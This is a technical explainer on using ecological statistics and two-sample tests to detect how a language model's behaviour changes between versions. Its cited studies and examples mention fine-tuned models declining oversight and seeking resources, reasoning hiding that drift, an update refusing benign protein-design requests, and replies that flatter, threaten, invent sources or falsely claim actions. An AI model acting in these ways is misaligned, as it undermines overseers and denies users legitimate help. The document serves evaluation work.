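Ecologists often use a permutation test called PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance), which Anderson (2001) introduced in *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance*. It needs several rows of counts from each group and compares the distances within groups with the distances between them. For g versions with n rows each and N rows in total, let d be the dissimilarity between two rows, such as Bray–Curtis:

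SS_total = (sum of d² over all pairs of rows) / N

SS_within = (sum of d² over pairs from the same version) / n

F = [(SS_total − SS_within) / (g − 1)] / [SS_within / (N − g)]

Suppose an evaluator draws two samples of 1,000 replies from each version in the running example. Samples of the same version differ by 0.025, and samples of different versions by 0.13. SS_total is then 0.0172, SS_within is 0.000625, and F is about 53.

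That is a very large F, but four rows are too few for a significant result. There are three ways to divide them into two pairs, and the real division is one of them, so P can't be lower than 1/3. With five samples from each version, there are 126 divisions and P can be as low as 0.008. The evaluator can also use one row per version for each prompt, and swap the two version labels within randomly chosen prompts.

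Researchers often report R², the share of the total variation that the groups account for, alongside PERMANOVA results. Manage and colleagues show that when the groups don't really differ, R² still averages (g − 1)/(N − 1) for N samples in g groups. For 20 samples in five groups this is 4/19, so randomly assigned labels appear to explain 21% of the variation on average. They recommend subtracting this average, or the average R² from PERMANOVA's label shuffles, from the observed R².

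An update can also change how much behaviour varies between prompts without changing the average. Suppose the old version refuses every prompt 10% of the time, while the new one always refuses a tenth of the prompts and never refuses the rest. Both versions refuse 10% of requests, but the new version's rows are much more spread out. Anderson warned that the test can respond to a difference in spread even if the groups have the same average composition. Readers might therefore mistake a significant result for a change in the overall mix of behaviours.

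*Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses* (Anderson, Walsh and colleagues, 2017) reports that PERMANOVA is robust to differences in spread if the groups are the same size. Otherwise, the test gives too many false alarms if the smaller group is more spread out and too few if the larger group is. The paper's modified F estimates each group's spread separately and kept the false alarm rate near the intended level in simulations. An evaluator can usually avoid the problem by giving both versions the same prompts.

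A companion test, PERMDISP, tests for differences in spread by comparing how far the rows in each group lie from their group's centre. If only PERMANOVA is significant, the average composition has probably changed. If only PERMDISP is significant, the evidence is for a change in spread alone. If both are significant, PRIMER-e's *Concluding remarks* say that the spread differs but the average may or may not, and suggest looking at plots and at the sizes of the distances.

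Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, used both tests on the internal activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B. They gave it 51 descriptions of depression, which psychiatrists had sorted into mood, physical symptoms and suicidality, and looked for the layer that separated the three groups best. They considered only layers where PERMDISP showed no significant difference in spread, to avoid mistaking such a difference for separation. Of these, layer 21 had the highest F, 6.91, and a PERMDISP P value of 0.43.

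This shows how the tests work together, but a high P value doesn't prove equal spread, especially with only eight descriptions of suicidality. The study compared topics within one model rather than successive versions. An evaluator of an update would compare versions instead of symptom groups, using the categories of the replies instead of activations.

### Measuring drift of known strength

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is the most thorough application of null comparisons to modified language models. Kaplan measured the percentage of answers that a classifier model labelled as aligned, meaning that they showed the desired behaviour, and didn't use ecological indices. The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

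The first of three question sets tested whether the model declined resources or powers beyond what a task needed, which Kaplan calls self-interest. The second tested whether the model accepted being stopped or modified. The first two sets each had 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts. The third had 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse.

Kaplan tested 40 combinations of model, fine-tuning and settings, and had each answer every prompt twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for accepting oversight and in none for harmful requests. These results are reassuring, but 40 comparisons are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A method with a true rate of 15% would still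 produce two or fewer false alarms about one time in 20.

Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors for a test at the 5% level. This was about 3 to 11 points on self-interest and 11 to 23 points on harmful requests. The self-interest figure was lowest for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave aligned answers about 95% of the time and so had little room to vary. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

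The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability on self-interest, so a better one would have helped little. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Kaplan resampled whole questions because answers to different wordings of a question were correlated. In some comparisons, this correlation tripled the variance, so 180 prompts were worth only about 60 independent ones. Kaplan makes the same point about an earlier misalignment test, which has only eight independent questions however many replies researchers collect.

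To check that the method could detect real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of harmful advice from that of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest.

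| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights already showed a 30-point change at 75%. Other measurements at 75% support this result. Activation readings for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to their final value, and the model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

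Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% version, the drop was 21 points without reasoning but only 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it was finished. Using 256 tokens of meaningless filler instead also seemed to hide some of the change, but this was less certain.

Kaplan offers three possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Finally, reasoning brought every version closer to 100% aligned answers, which left less room for differences, though this can't account for a gap of 30 points. The experiments don't settle the question, and larger models may behave differently.

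Another weakness of the comparisons with reasoning on is that Kaplan ran some of the fine-tuned versions on different servers from the version they were compared with. The unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which could hide or imitate a small change, but not one of 30 points. An evaluator should still run both versions on the same server where possible, and with reasoning both on and off, because a null comparison made only with reasoning on doesn't measure the noise with reasoning off.

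### When an overall score hides a change

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run with 47 questions on seven dimensions of behaviour, such as honesty about errors and holding to a correct answer under pressure. With reasoning on, fine-tuning on entirely harmful advice changed the overall share of aligned answers by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, although the evidence for the oversight drop was borderline.

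Averaging explains much of this. If the seven dimensions had equal weight and the other five hadn't changed, the average would have fallen by (18 + 16)/7, or 4.9 points, which is well within the interval. The 18- and 16-point falls were probably overestimates, because Kaplan selected the dimensions that had changed most. With new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points, and the fall in acceptance of oversight was too small to be reliable.

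With Bray–Curtis, unlike an average score, a rise in one kind of behaviour can't cancel a fall in another if the two have separate categories. But like an average, it dilutes a change that affects only some of the prompts. If a seventh of the prompts concern self-interest and 18% of the replies to them move to another category, this adds 0.18/7, or 0.026, to the index for the whole table, which is about the noise floor for 1,000 replies in the running example.

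Any single index can miss a large change in a small part of the table, however the evaluator weights rare categories. A safer approach is to choose a few groups of prompts in advance, such as medical questions or requests for power, and calculate an index and a noise floor for each. The correction for trying several indices must then also cover the groups.

### What "no change found" means

A test can fail to find a change because there was none or because the sample was too small. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator can report an equivalence bound, the largest change compatible with the data. Kaplan takes the 90% interval for the change and finds the smallest range around zero that contains it. A 90% interval is enough because it leaves a 5% risk on each side.

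| Comparison on self-interest | Change | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama, correct advice compared with no fine-tuning | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |

None of the three changes was statistically significant, but only the first result rules out a change of 5 points. Its bound of 2.9 points doesn't account for variation between servers, and it applies only with reasoning on, because the same weights differed by 30 points with reasoning off.

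Bray–Curtis can't be negative, so an evaluator needs only an upper bound. Sampling errors can't shift the index by more than their own size, measured on the Bray–Curtis scale. For 1,000 independent replies as varied as those in the running example, that size is below about 0.046 in 95% of cases. If the observed index is 0.03, which is close to the floor, the true value could therefore be as high as 0.03 + 0.046 = 0.076. With 100 replies from each version and an observed index of 0.08, the true value could be as high as 0.23.

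Before seeing the results, the evaluator should decide how large a change would matter. Kaplan treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but didn't formally fix that limit before taking the measurements. To show that the true Bray–Curtis value is below 0.05, a developer will typically need about 2,000 independent replies from each version, even if the update changed nothing. It will need more if answers to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

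With a very large sample, a change can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 100,000 replies from each version, the noise floor in the running example is 0.0025, so an index of 0.01 would be clear evidence of a change. But that index would mean that only 1% of replies had moved to another category, and whether that is acceptable depends on the category.

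## Finding which behaviours and prompts changed

Once a test shows that an update changed the model's behaviour, the evaluator still has to find out where. A Bray–Curtis value of 0.128 could come from a small shift on every prompt or from a complete reversal on one prompt in eight, and a developer would respond differently to the two cases.

### Pooled and prompt-by-prompt change

The table puts numbers on the earlier example of an update that reverses a model's behaviour on two prompts.

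| | Old refusal rate | New refusal rate | Bray–Curtis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Prompt B | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Both prompts pooled | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average of the two prompts' values is 1, the highest possible, while the pooled value is 0. When every prompt has the same number of replies, the pooled value cannot exceed the average, because pooling lets a rise on one prompt cancel a fall on another. If the pooled value equals the average, no behaviour rose on one prompt and fell on another.

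An evaluator should report both values, each with its own noise floor. The average has the higher floor, so some gap between the two values is normal even if nothing changed.

Agreement on single cases and agreement in the pooled figures can move in opposite directions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions sometimes brought a model's simulated answers closer to those of individual people while the pooled answers fitted worse.

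In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for different proteins: a human protein (benign), one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (dual-use).

The overall refusal rate was 75.0% for both Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and very few replies changed in opposite directions. The researchers paired each reply from one version with a reply from the other to the same prompt. Three of the 703 pairs changed from refusal to non-refusal and three changed the other way, so the average change per prompt, ignoring direction, was at most 6/703, or 0.9%.

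From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the refusal rate rose to 90.9%. Of the 703 pairs, 112 changed to refusal and one changed back, so the pooled change was 111/703, or 15.8%, and the average change per prompt was at most 113/703, or 16.1%. The pooled figure measures the size of the change correctly but doesn't show which prompts changed. The earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 4.7 had become more careful about dangerous organisms. By majority vote over the five replies, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had not, and 21 of them were benign. Across all benign prompts, the refusal rate rose from 33.3% to 76.6%.

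Weidener and colleagues point out that these refusals may come from a filter in Anthropic's service rather than from the model, since 99.8% of them cited safety policy. The comparison shows which requests the change affected, but not which part of the system caused it.

### Comparing the same sites at two times

*A temporal beta‐diversity index to identify sites that have changed* (Legendre, 2019) gives ecologists a method for finding which sites changed most between two surveys. An evaluator can apply it by treating each prompt as a site and the two model versions as the two surveys.

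For each site, the method adds up three quantities over all species:

A = Σ (the smaller of the two counts)

B = Σ (the amount by which the count fell, if it fell)

C = Σ (the amount by which the count rose, if it rose)

The temporal beta-diversity index is then

D = (B + C) / (2A + B + C)

This is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity for counts, or the Sørensen dissimilarity for presence–absence data, calculated separately for each site. Dividing B and C by the same denominator splits it into a loss and a gain. Legendre also allows other indices, such as the Hellinger distance, but they can't be split this way.

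A permutation test is then used to find sites where D is exceptionally high. For each species separately, it shuffles the pairs of counts among the sites, keeping each site's first and second count together. It then recalculates D for every site. A site's P value is the share of shuffles in which its D is at least as high as its original value. Because the test runs once per site, the P values need a correction for the number of sites.

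Legendre tried the method on an experiment with 12 outdoor tanks containing 178 species of invertebrates. Four tanks received no insecticide, and the other eight received one of four doses, with two tanks per dose. Legendre compared a survey from one week after the treatment with a much later one, done after the animals had recovered.

| Dose (micrograms per litre) | Bray–Curtis | Euclidean distance |
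|---|---|---|
| 0 (four tanks) | 0.41 to 0.46 | 22.4 to 26.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 and 0.44 | 27.2 and 24.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 and 0.49 | 26.4 and 27.1 |
| 6 | 0.47 and 0.62 | 23.3 and 24.8 |
| 44 | 0.74 and 0.67 | 29.8 and 27.7 |

With Bray–Curtis, the test flagged both tanks that received the highest dose (corrected P values of 0.001 and 0.020). Four other ecological indices based on abundance flagged the same two tanks. Euclidean distance was also highest in these tanks, but the differences from the other tanks were too small for the test to flag any. The Sørensen index flagged one more tank, which had received the second-highest dose. In that tank, the return of missing species was a clearer sign of recovery than the rise in abundance.

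The untreated tanks changed by more than 0.4 between the surveys, but the test flagged none of them. The test is designed to exclude change that all sites share, such as the effect of the season, and to find the sites that changed more than that.

### Why the test suits tanks better than prompts

The test disregards change that all prompts share, which is a serious drawback when the update affects every prompt in the same way. Suppose the old version answered every prompt and the new one refuses them all. D is then 1 for every prompt, in the real data and in every shuffle, so every P value is 1 and the test flags nothing. The test can therefore find no exceptional prompts even when the model has become useless. In Legendre's simulations, the test worked well as long as fewer than half of the sites were exceptional. An evaluator has to test the whole comparison before looking for exceptional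 prompts.

The shuffling also assumes that any prompt's counts could have belonged to any other prompt, which is unrealistic for language models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Llama 3.1 8B's replies received the same label all 20 times for 68% of the requests. Stability also depended on the subject. For 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

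The same value of D can therefore be stronger evidence of a change for one prompt than for another. If both versions refuse a prompt half the time, two samples of five replies will differ by 0.4 or more in 34% of cases by chance. For a prompt that the old version refuses almost every time, a difference of 0.4 would be good evidence of a change. A test that shuffles counts across prompts applies the same standard to both.

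Even a real change in the replies to one prompt may come from a tiny change to the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, study prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply. They prove that at very low temperatures, even a minute change to the model can shift the balance between tied tokens, while replies to a prompt with one clear favourite hardly change. To find such prompts, they send each candidate three times at the lowest temperature and keep those whose replies don't all start with the same token. These prompts are excellent for detecting that a provider has changed something, at a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods, but they are a poor guide to how much users will notice because the evaluator has selected them for their sensitivity.

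The shuffles can also produce impossible counts. Legendre shuffles each species separately because most ecologists think that species respond to their surroundings individually. Labels can't vary individually, because each reply has only one, so a reply that becomes a refusal is no longer an answer. Separate shuffles could give a prompt with five replies five answers from one prompt and five refusals from another. Moving all of a prompt's counts together would avoid this, but would only reorder the existing values of D. With 200 prompts, the one that changed most would get a P value of about 1/200, and correcting for 200 tests would raise it to 1.

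According to the manual page for adespatial's *TBI*, sites with very few species can have a high D through sampling variation alone. This applies to nearly every prompt here, because the five replies to a prompt usually show only one or two behaviours.

The index is still a good way to rank prompts for reading. Shuffling the version labels among a prompt's own replies is a better way to test that prompt, because a prompt with varied replies then needs a larger difference between versions to count as changed. But five replies from each version are too few to test many prompts this way. Ten replies can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so even a complete reversal has a P value of 2/252, or 0.008. With 200 prompts, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.00025, which a complete reversal can reach only with at least eight replies from each version.

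Working in two stages needs fewer replies. The evaluator ranks all 200 prompts using five replies from each version, picks the 20 with the highest D, and draws 20 new replies to each of these from both versions. The correction then covers only 20 tests, so the threshold is 0.0025. A rise from 4 refusals in 20 replies to 16 in 20 has a P value of about 0.0004, well below this threshold. The second stage needs new replies because the evaluator chose these prompts for their high D values, and some of those values were high by chance.

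### Losses and gains

On a coral reef or in a tank, the total number of organisms can rise or fall, so losses and gains give separate information. Legendre reanalysed the Indonesian reef that bleached in 1982–83 and found that losses made up 96% of the average change in coral cover between 1981 and 1983. In the presence-absence data, the loss was 0.77 and the gain 0.06. Between 1981 and 1985, the loss was only 0.51 and the gain was 0.19, because some species had returned and others had appeared for the first time. The total dissimilarity from 1981 then stayed at about 0.75 until the surveys ended in 1988, so the reef had settled into a different mix of species.

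For a table of replies, splitting the change into losses and gains is usually uninformative. If both versions have the same number of replies and each reply has one label, the total rise in label counts always equals the total fall. In the running example both are 128, so the loss and the gain are each 0.064. The software marks each site with a plus sign if gains are larger, a minus sign if losses are larger and a zero if they are equal, so here it would print a zero for every prompt.

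The split becomes informative if the totals can differ, for example when we count the prompts on which each behaviour occurs. In the earlier table of prompt counts, the decreases add up to 41 and the increases to 51, out of a combined total of 646, so the loss is 0.063 and the gain is 0.079. The gain is larger because the new version produced an average of 1.64 different behaviours per prompt, compared with 1.59 for the old one. Replies to the same prompt have become slightly more varied, but this does not mean that the model is doing more.

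An evaluator can also restrict the table to a group of behaviours. The running example has four that are clearly unwanted: flattery, invented sources, threats and false claims to have acted. Both versions have ten cases in total, so a count of unwanted replies would not have changed. But the update replaced most of the old version's faults with different ones. Flattery fell by 8 and the other three rose by 8 in total, so the Bray–Curtis value within this group is 16/20, or 0.8.

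### How much each behaviour contributes

Bray–Curtis is a sum over categories, so an evaluator can calculate exactly how much each behaviour contributes to it. The table shows these contributions for the running example, along with those for the squared Hellinger distance, which gives rare behaviours more weight.

| Behaviour category | Change in replies | Share of Bray–Curtis | Share of squared Hellinger distance |
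|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | +70 | 27% | 25% |
| Complies | −60 | 23% | 3% |
| Complies with a caveat | −60 | 23% | 14% |
| Asks a question | +50 | 20% | 27% |
| Flatters | −8 | 3% | 18% |
| Threatens the user | +4 | 2% | 9% |
| Invents a source | +3 | 1% | 2% |
| Falsely claims to have acted | +1 | 0.4% | 2% |

Four common behaviours account for 94% of the Bray–Curtis value of 0.128. The refusals and questions are a good starting point for explaining that value, but the bottom of the table is a better one for finding new faults.

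The table contains only net changes, so it can't show how the old version responded to the requests that the new one refuses. The 70 extra refusals might have replaced plain answers, answers with a caveat, or both. If the counts for each prompt show that the prompts with more refusals also have fewer answers with a caveat, the new version is probably refusing requests that the old one answered with a caveat.

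Legendre also describes a test for whether a single species changed across all sites, and it transfers well to prompts. For each prompt, the test randomly swaps the behaviour's counts between the two versions or leaves them alone. If the update didn't affect the behaviour, the swapped counts are as likely as the original ones, whatever the prompt.

In the running example, threats occur on three prompts in the new version and on none in the old one. All three differences point the same way in two of the eight possible combinations of swaps, so P is 0.25. Flattery occurs on six prompts in the old version and on none in the new one, so P is 2/64, or 0.03. The Bonferroni correction for eight behaviours raises this to 0.25. A behaviour that only one version shows would have to occur on at least nine prompts to pass the corrected threshold.

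The threats still matter, because four real threats prove that the new version can threaten users. We don't know whether the update caused this or whether the old version would also have threatened users in a larger sample. The quickest way to find out would be to collect more replies from both versions to the three prompts concerned.

### Turnover and nestedness

When an incidence index changes, it can be because new behaviours replaced old ones or because one version simply shows more behaviours than the other. The ecologist Andrés Baselga proposed a way to separate these in 2010. It starts from an index named after George Gaylord Simpson, which is unrelated to Simpson's diversity index. With a for the number of shared behaviours, and b and c for those found only in the old or only in the new version,

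turnover = min(b, c) / (a + min(b, c))

nestedness = Sørensen − turnover

If the new version keeps all the old behaviours and adds some, the old set is nested inside the new one, so b and turnover are both 0 and the whole Sørensen value is nestedness. If the new version drops as many behaviours as it adds, nestedness is 0 and the whole value is turnover.

The running example has five shared behaviours, one lost and two gained:

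turnover = 1/6 = 0.167

nestedness = 3/13 − 1/6 = 0.231 − 0.167 = 0.064

One could read this as one behaviour replacing another, plus one extra behaviour, but the nestedness depends entirely on the single reply labelled as a false claim. Without that reply, each version would have one behaviour the other lacked, turnover would still be 0.167, and nestedness would be exactly 0.

Šizling, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematically and biologically consistent framework for presence–absence pairwise indices*, counted 4,160 citations of Baselga's paper, but they argue that the split doesn't measure what its name suggests. A nestedness of 0 can mean that two versions are identical or that they have equally many behaviours and none in common, because Sørensen and turnover are both 1 in the second case.

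They also object that subtracting one index from another doesn't remove its effect. Sørensen and Jaccard can each be calculated from the other, so if subtraction isolated nestedness, the nestedness values from the two indices should also be convertible into each other, but they aren't. János Podani and Dénes Schmera proposed a rival method, which *Comparing methods to separate components of beta diversity* compares with Baselga's. Their method counts 2 × min(b, c) as replacement and the difference between b and c as a difference in richness, the number of species. The table applies all three calculations to the running example.

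| Method | Replacement | Remainder | Replacement as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselga, with Sørensen | 0.167 | 0.064 | 72% |
| Baselga, with Jaccard | 0.286 | 0.089 | 76% |
| Podani and Schmera, with Sørensen | 0.154 | 0.077 | 67% |

The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Šizling and colleagues reanalysed a global tree study that had used Baselga's method. In places where the climate had changed more, turnover was lower (0.48 instead of 0.68) and nestedness was higher (0.32 instead of 0.11), which under Baselga's method meant that tree communities there had become more alike. The reanalysis found no trend in the overlap between communities, but a growing gap between species-rich and species-poor ones, which made them less alike.

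The dispute is partly about the word "turnover". Baselga uses it for one-for-one replacement, while Šizling and colleagues use it for any change in the list of species, a difference they acknowledge. Their objection to the subtraction doesn't depend on which definition is used. They recommend reporting two indices that can't be converted into each other, such as Jaccard and Simpson's, together with the number of species, because every other presence–absence index can be calculated from these.

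With only two versions, an evaluator can more simply report that five behaviours stayed, one disappeared and two appeared. The partitions use no information beyond these three counts, and a list of the behaviours' names is even more useful.

### Comparing many versions

A developer with a long series of checkpoints may want to know which of them behaves unusually and which behaviours vary most. Legendre and De Cáceres offer a measure for each. The table now has one row per version. The evaluator first replaces every share with its square root, as in the Hellinger distance, because raw counts would bring back the problems of Euclidean distance. Let yᵢⱼ be the result for version i and behaviour j, and ȳⱼ the average for that behaviour over all versions:

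SS = Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)²

contribution of behaviour j = Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)² / SS

contribution of version i = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)² / SS

Ecologists call these the species contribution and the local contribution to beta diversity. Each set of contributions adds up to 1. Dividing SS by one less than the number of versions gives the total beta diversity, which lies between 0 and 1 for square-rooted shares.

For two versions, the species contributions are the Hellinger shares in the earlier table. The local contributions are useless because both versions are equally far from their average, so each contributes exactly half.

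With five versions, local contributions can identify a single odd one. Suppose four checkpoints all have the old column of the running example and one has the new column. The unusual checkpoint contributes 80% of the total and each of the others 5%. But if five checkpoints have the old column and the next five have the new one, every checkpoint contributes 10%, even though behaviour changed halfway through. To find a lasting shift like this, the evaluator has to compare each version with the one before it.

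An unusual version may be better or worse than the others. In the fish survey of the Doubs River, two of the 29 sites had significantly high local contributions. Legendre and De Cáceres note that sites with high values included clean upstream waters that deserve protection and stretches polluted by farming that need restoration. Sites with fewer species also tended to have higher local contributions (correlation −0.60). Similarly, a checkpoint might stand out because it had stopped flattering users or because it had started answering every prompt the same way.

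The brown trout had the highest species contribution in the river because its numbers varied most from site to site. For a series of checkpoints, the equivalent would be a list of the behaviours that training changes most. An evaluator has to calculate this list from the table of counts. A matrix of Bray–Curtis values between versions is enough to calculate the local contributions, but it doesn't include the counts for each behaviour.

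## Comparing the indices with regression tests and other measures

The ecological indices can detect only changes that the evaluator's categories capture, and a regression test can detect only faults that someone thought to check for. Several other methods compare two versions' replies without predefined categories or checks. Some are better at detecting a change, but most can't identify what changed.

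### Kernel two-sample tests

A company that sells access to an open model may run a compressed or altered copy to save money. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) studied how a customer could detect this from the replies alone. An evaluator can use their method to test an update, with the old version's replies as the reference.

The method needs a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two replies are. The test compares the average similarity within each version with the average similarity between them:

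MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function, called a kernel, to compare the average similarity of replies within each version with the average similarity between versions. If the versions behave identically, these three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. The kernel scores two replies to different prompts as 0, so opposite changes on different prompts can't cancel out. As with the indices, shuffling the version labels gives a P value.

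A kernel that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others can in principle detect any difference, but long replies almost never repeat, so nearly every score in a small sample is 0. Gao and colleagues had more success with a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. They collected an average of 10 continuations per model for each of 25 opening phrases from Wikipedia. They then tried to tell five Llama and Mistral models from copies altered by compression or by watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test's median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

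The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A narrow update can therefore change behaviour well outside its subject. In the comparison most like an ordinary update, between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, it detected the difference 76% of the time. In audits that cost less than a dollar each, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 differed from the weights Meta had published.

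Kernel tests and ecological indices meet if the kernel compares labels instead of texts. Wang and colleagues show that a kernel that scores 1 for two replies with the same label and 0 otherwise turns MMD² into the squared distance between the shares. For the running example, with prompts pooled,

MMD² = 0.5298 + 0.4529 − 2 × 0.4840 = 0.0147

Dividing this squared distance by 0.5298 + 0.4529 gives the Morisita–Horn dissimilarity, 0.015. Rare behaviours therefore hardly affect a kernel test on labels, just as they hardly affect Morisita–Horn. Two samples of 1,000 replies from the old version would have an average squared distance of 0.00094, so the update as a whole stands out clearly, but the four threats contribute only 0.000016 to the squared distance between versions.

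### How much a kernel test can miss

Later studies found that the kernel test had much lower power against some alterations. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method. For each prompt, their method takes one reply from the suspect model and 100 from the reference model, then ranks the suspect reply among the 100 by how predictable its tokens are to the reference model. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. This method was usually more sensitive than the kernel test, but it needs the reference model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models often withhold.

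Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit compression of Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the replies came from the compressed copy. The kernel test averaged 0.04 for Gemma and 0.09 for Mistral, while false alarms alone would give about 0.05. Both tests did well when the suspect model had a hidden system prompt telling it to ignore its safety training.

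In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found that the kernel test had less than 20% power against compressed copies of smaller models. It had more power with larger models, but only if most replies came from the compressed copy. When one reply in five came from that copy, the test flagged a difference about as often as it would by chance. These results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who reported good power against every alteration except storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. An evaluator who relies on a kernel test should first try it on a change of known size, as Kaplan did with fine-tuned models.

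The kernel test can also be too sensitive to trivial differences. One company's service left out the space at the start of every Mistral reply. This shifted all later characters by one position, so hardly any matched, and the test reported a difference in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test reported a difference in 21% of trials. Wang and colleagues had a similar result when they gave five small models a system prompt of a single space. The kernel test on text reported a different model in three of the five cases, while their test of tool choices did so in none.

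Testing tool choices makes the method less sensitive to such trivial details, but it can still miss a partial change. When Wang and colleagues secretly sent some requests for GPT-5.4 to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, their test found a difference at 70% of requests but not at 60%.

They also varied the numbers of prompts and replies. The test told apart 99% of pairs of different models with 10 prompts and 25 replies to each, but only 69% with 60 prompts and 5 replies to each, even though the second sample was slightly larger. Many prompts with few replies give a better estimate of the overall change, as the earlier calculation showed, but this kind of test detects differences better with more replies per prompt. An evaluator who wants both can add about 20 prompts with 25 replies each to the main set.

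### Distances between embeddings

Another way to avoid categories is to turn each reply into an embedding and measure how far apart the two versions' replies to the same prompt are. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, did this for 32 models from six families, from GPT-2 to models released in 2026. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts once, and the distance between two models is the average over the prompts:

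distance = mean ‖embedding of old reply − embedding of new reply‖

For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest other model came from the same family. GPT-2 was the most unusual, at an average distance of 88.5 from the others. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, had a distance of only 6.8, although OpenAI released them more than two years apart. Later models tended to be closer than earlier ones to models from other companies.

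The results didn't depend much on the details of the method. Three other embedding programs, one of them 73 times smaller, ranked the pairs of models similarly (correlations of 0.92 to 0.93). So did an MMD that compared the embeddings of single tokens instead of whole replies (0.98). This agreement is good evidence for the map of model families, but it was found among models that differ greatly, so it doesn't show that the method can rank two small updates to one model.

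The main problem with measuring an update this way is that a version's distance from itself isn't zero. Suppose the old version complies with a prompt half the time and refuses otherwise, and that a compliant reply and a refusal are 10 units apart. Two replies from this version are 5 units apart on average. If an update makes the model always comply, an old reply and a new one also average 5 units apart, so the distance is the same whether the update changed nothing or removed every refusal.

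Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that random variation between replies affects their distances. The remedy is to subtract the distances within each version, which gives a quantity that statisticians call the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × mean(old, new) − mean(old, old) − mean(new, new)

Another measure takes twice the average distance between replies from different versions and subtracts the average distance between replies within each version. In the example, this gives 2 × 5 − 5 − 5 = 0 if nothing changed and 2 × 5 − 5 − 0 = 5 if the refusals disappeared. It requires at least two replies to each prompt from each version. The result is also in units that most readers won't understand, whereas Bray–Curtis is a share of replies.

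### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p, r) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / rᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence works badly on a table of behaviours. If the old version shows a behaviour that the new one never does, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. In the running example this happens in both directions, because flattery disappeared and threats appeared. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each version with the pooled replies.

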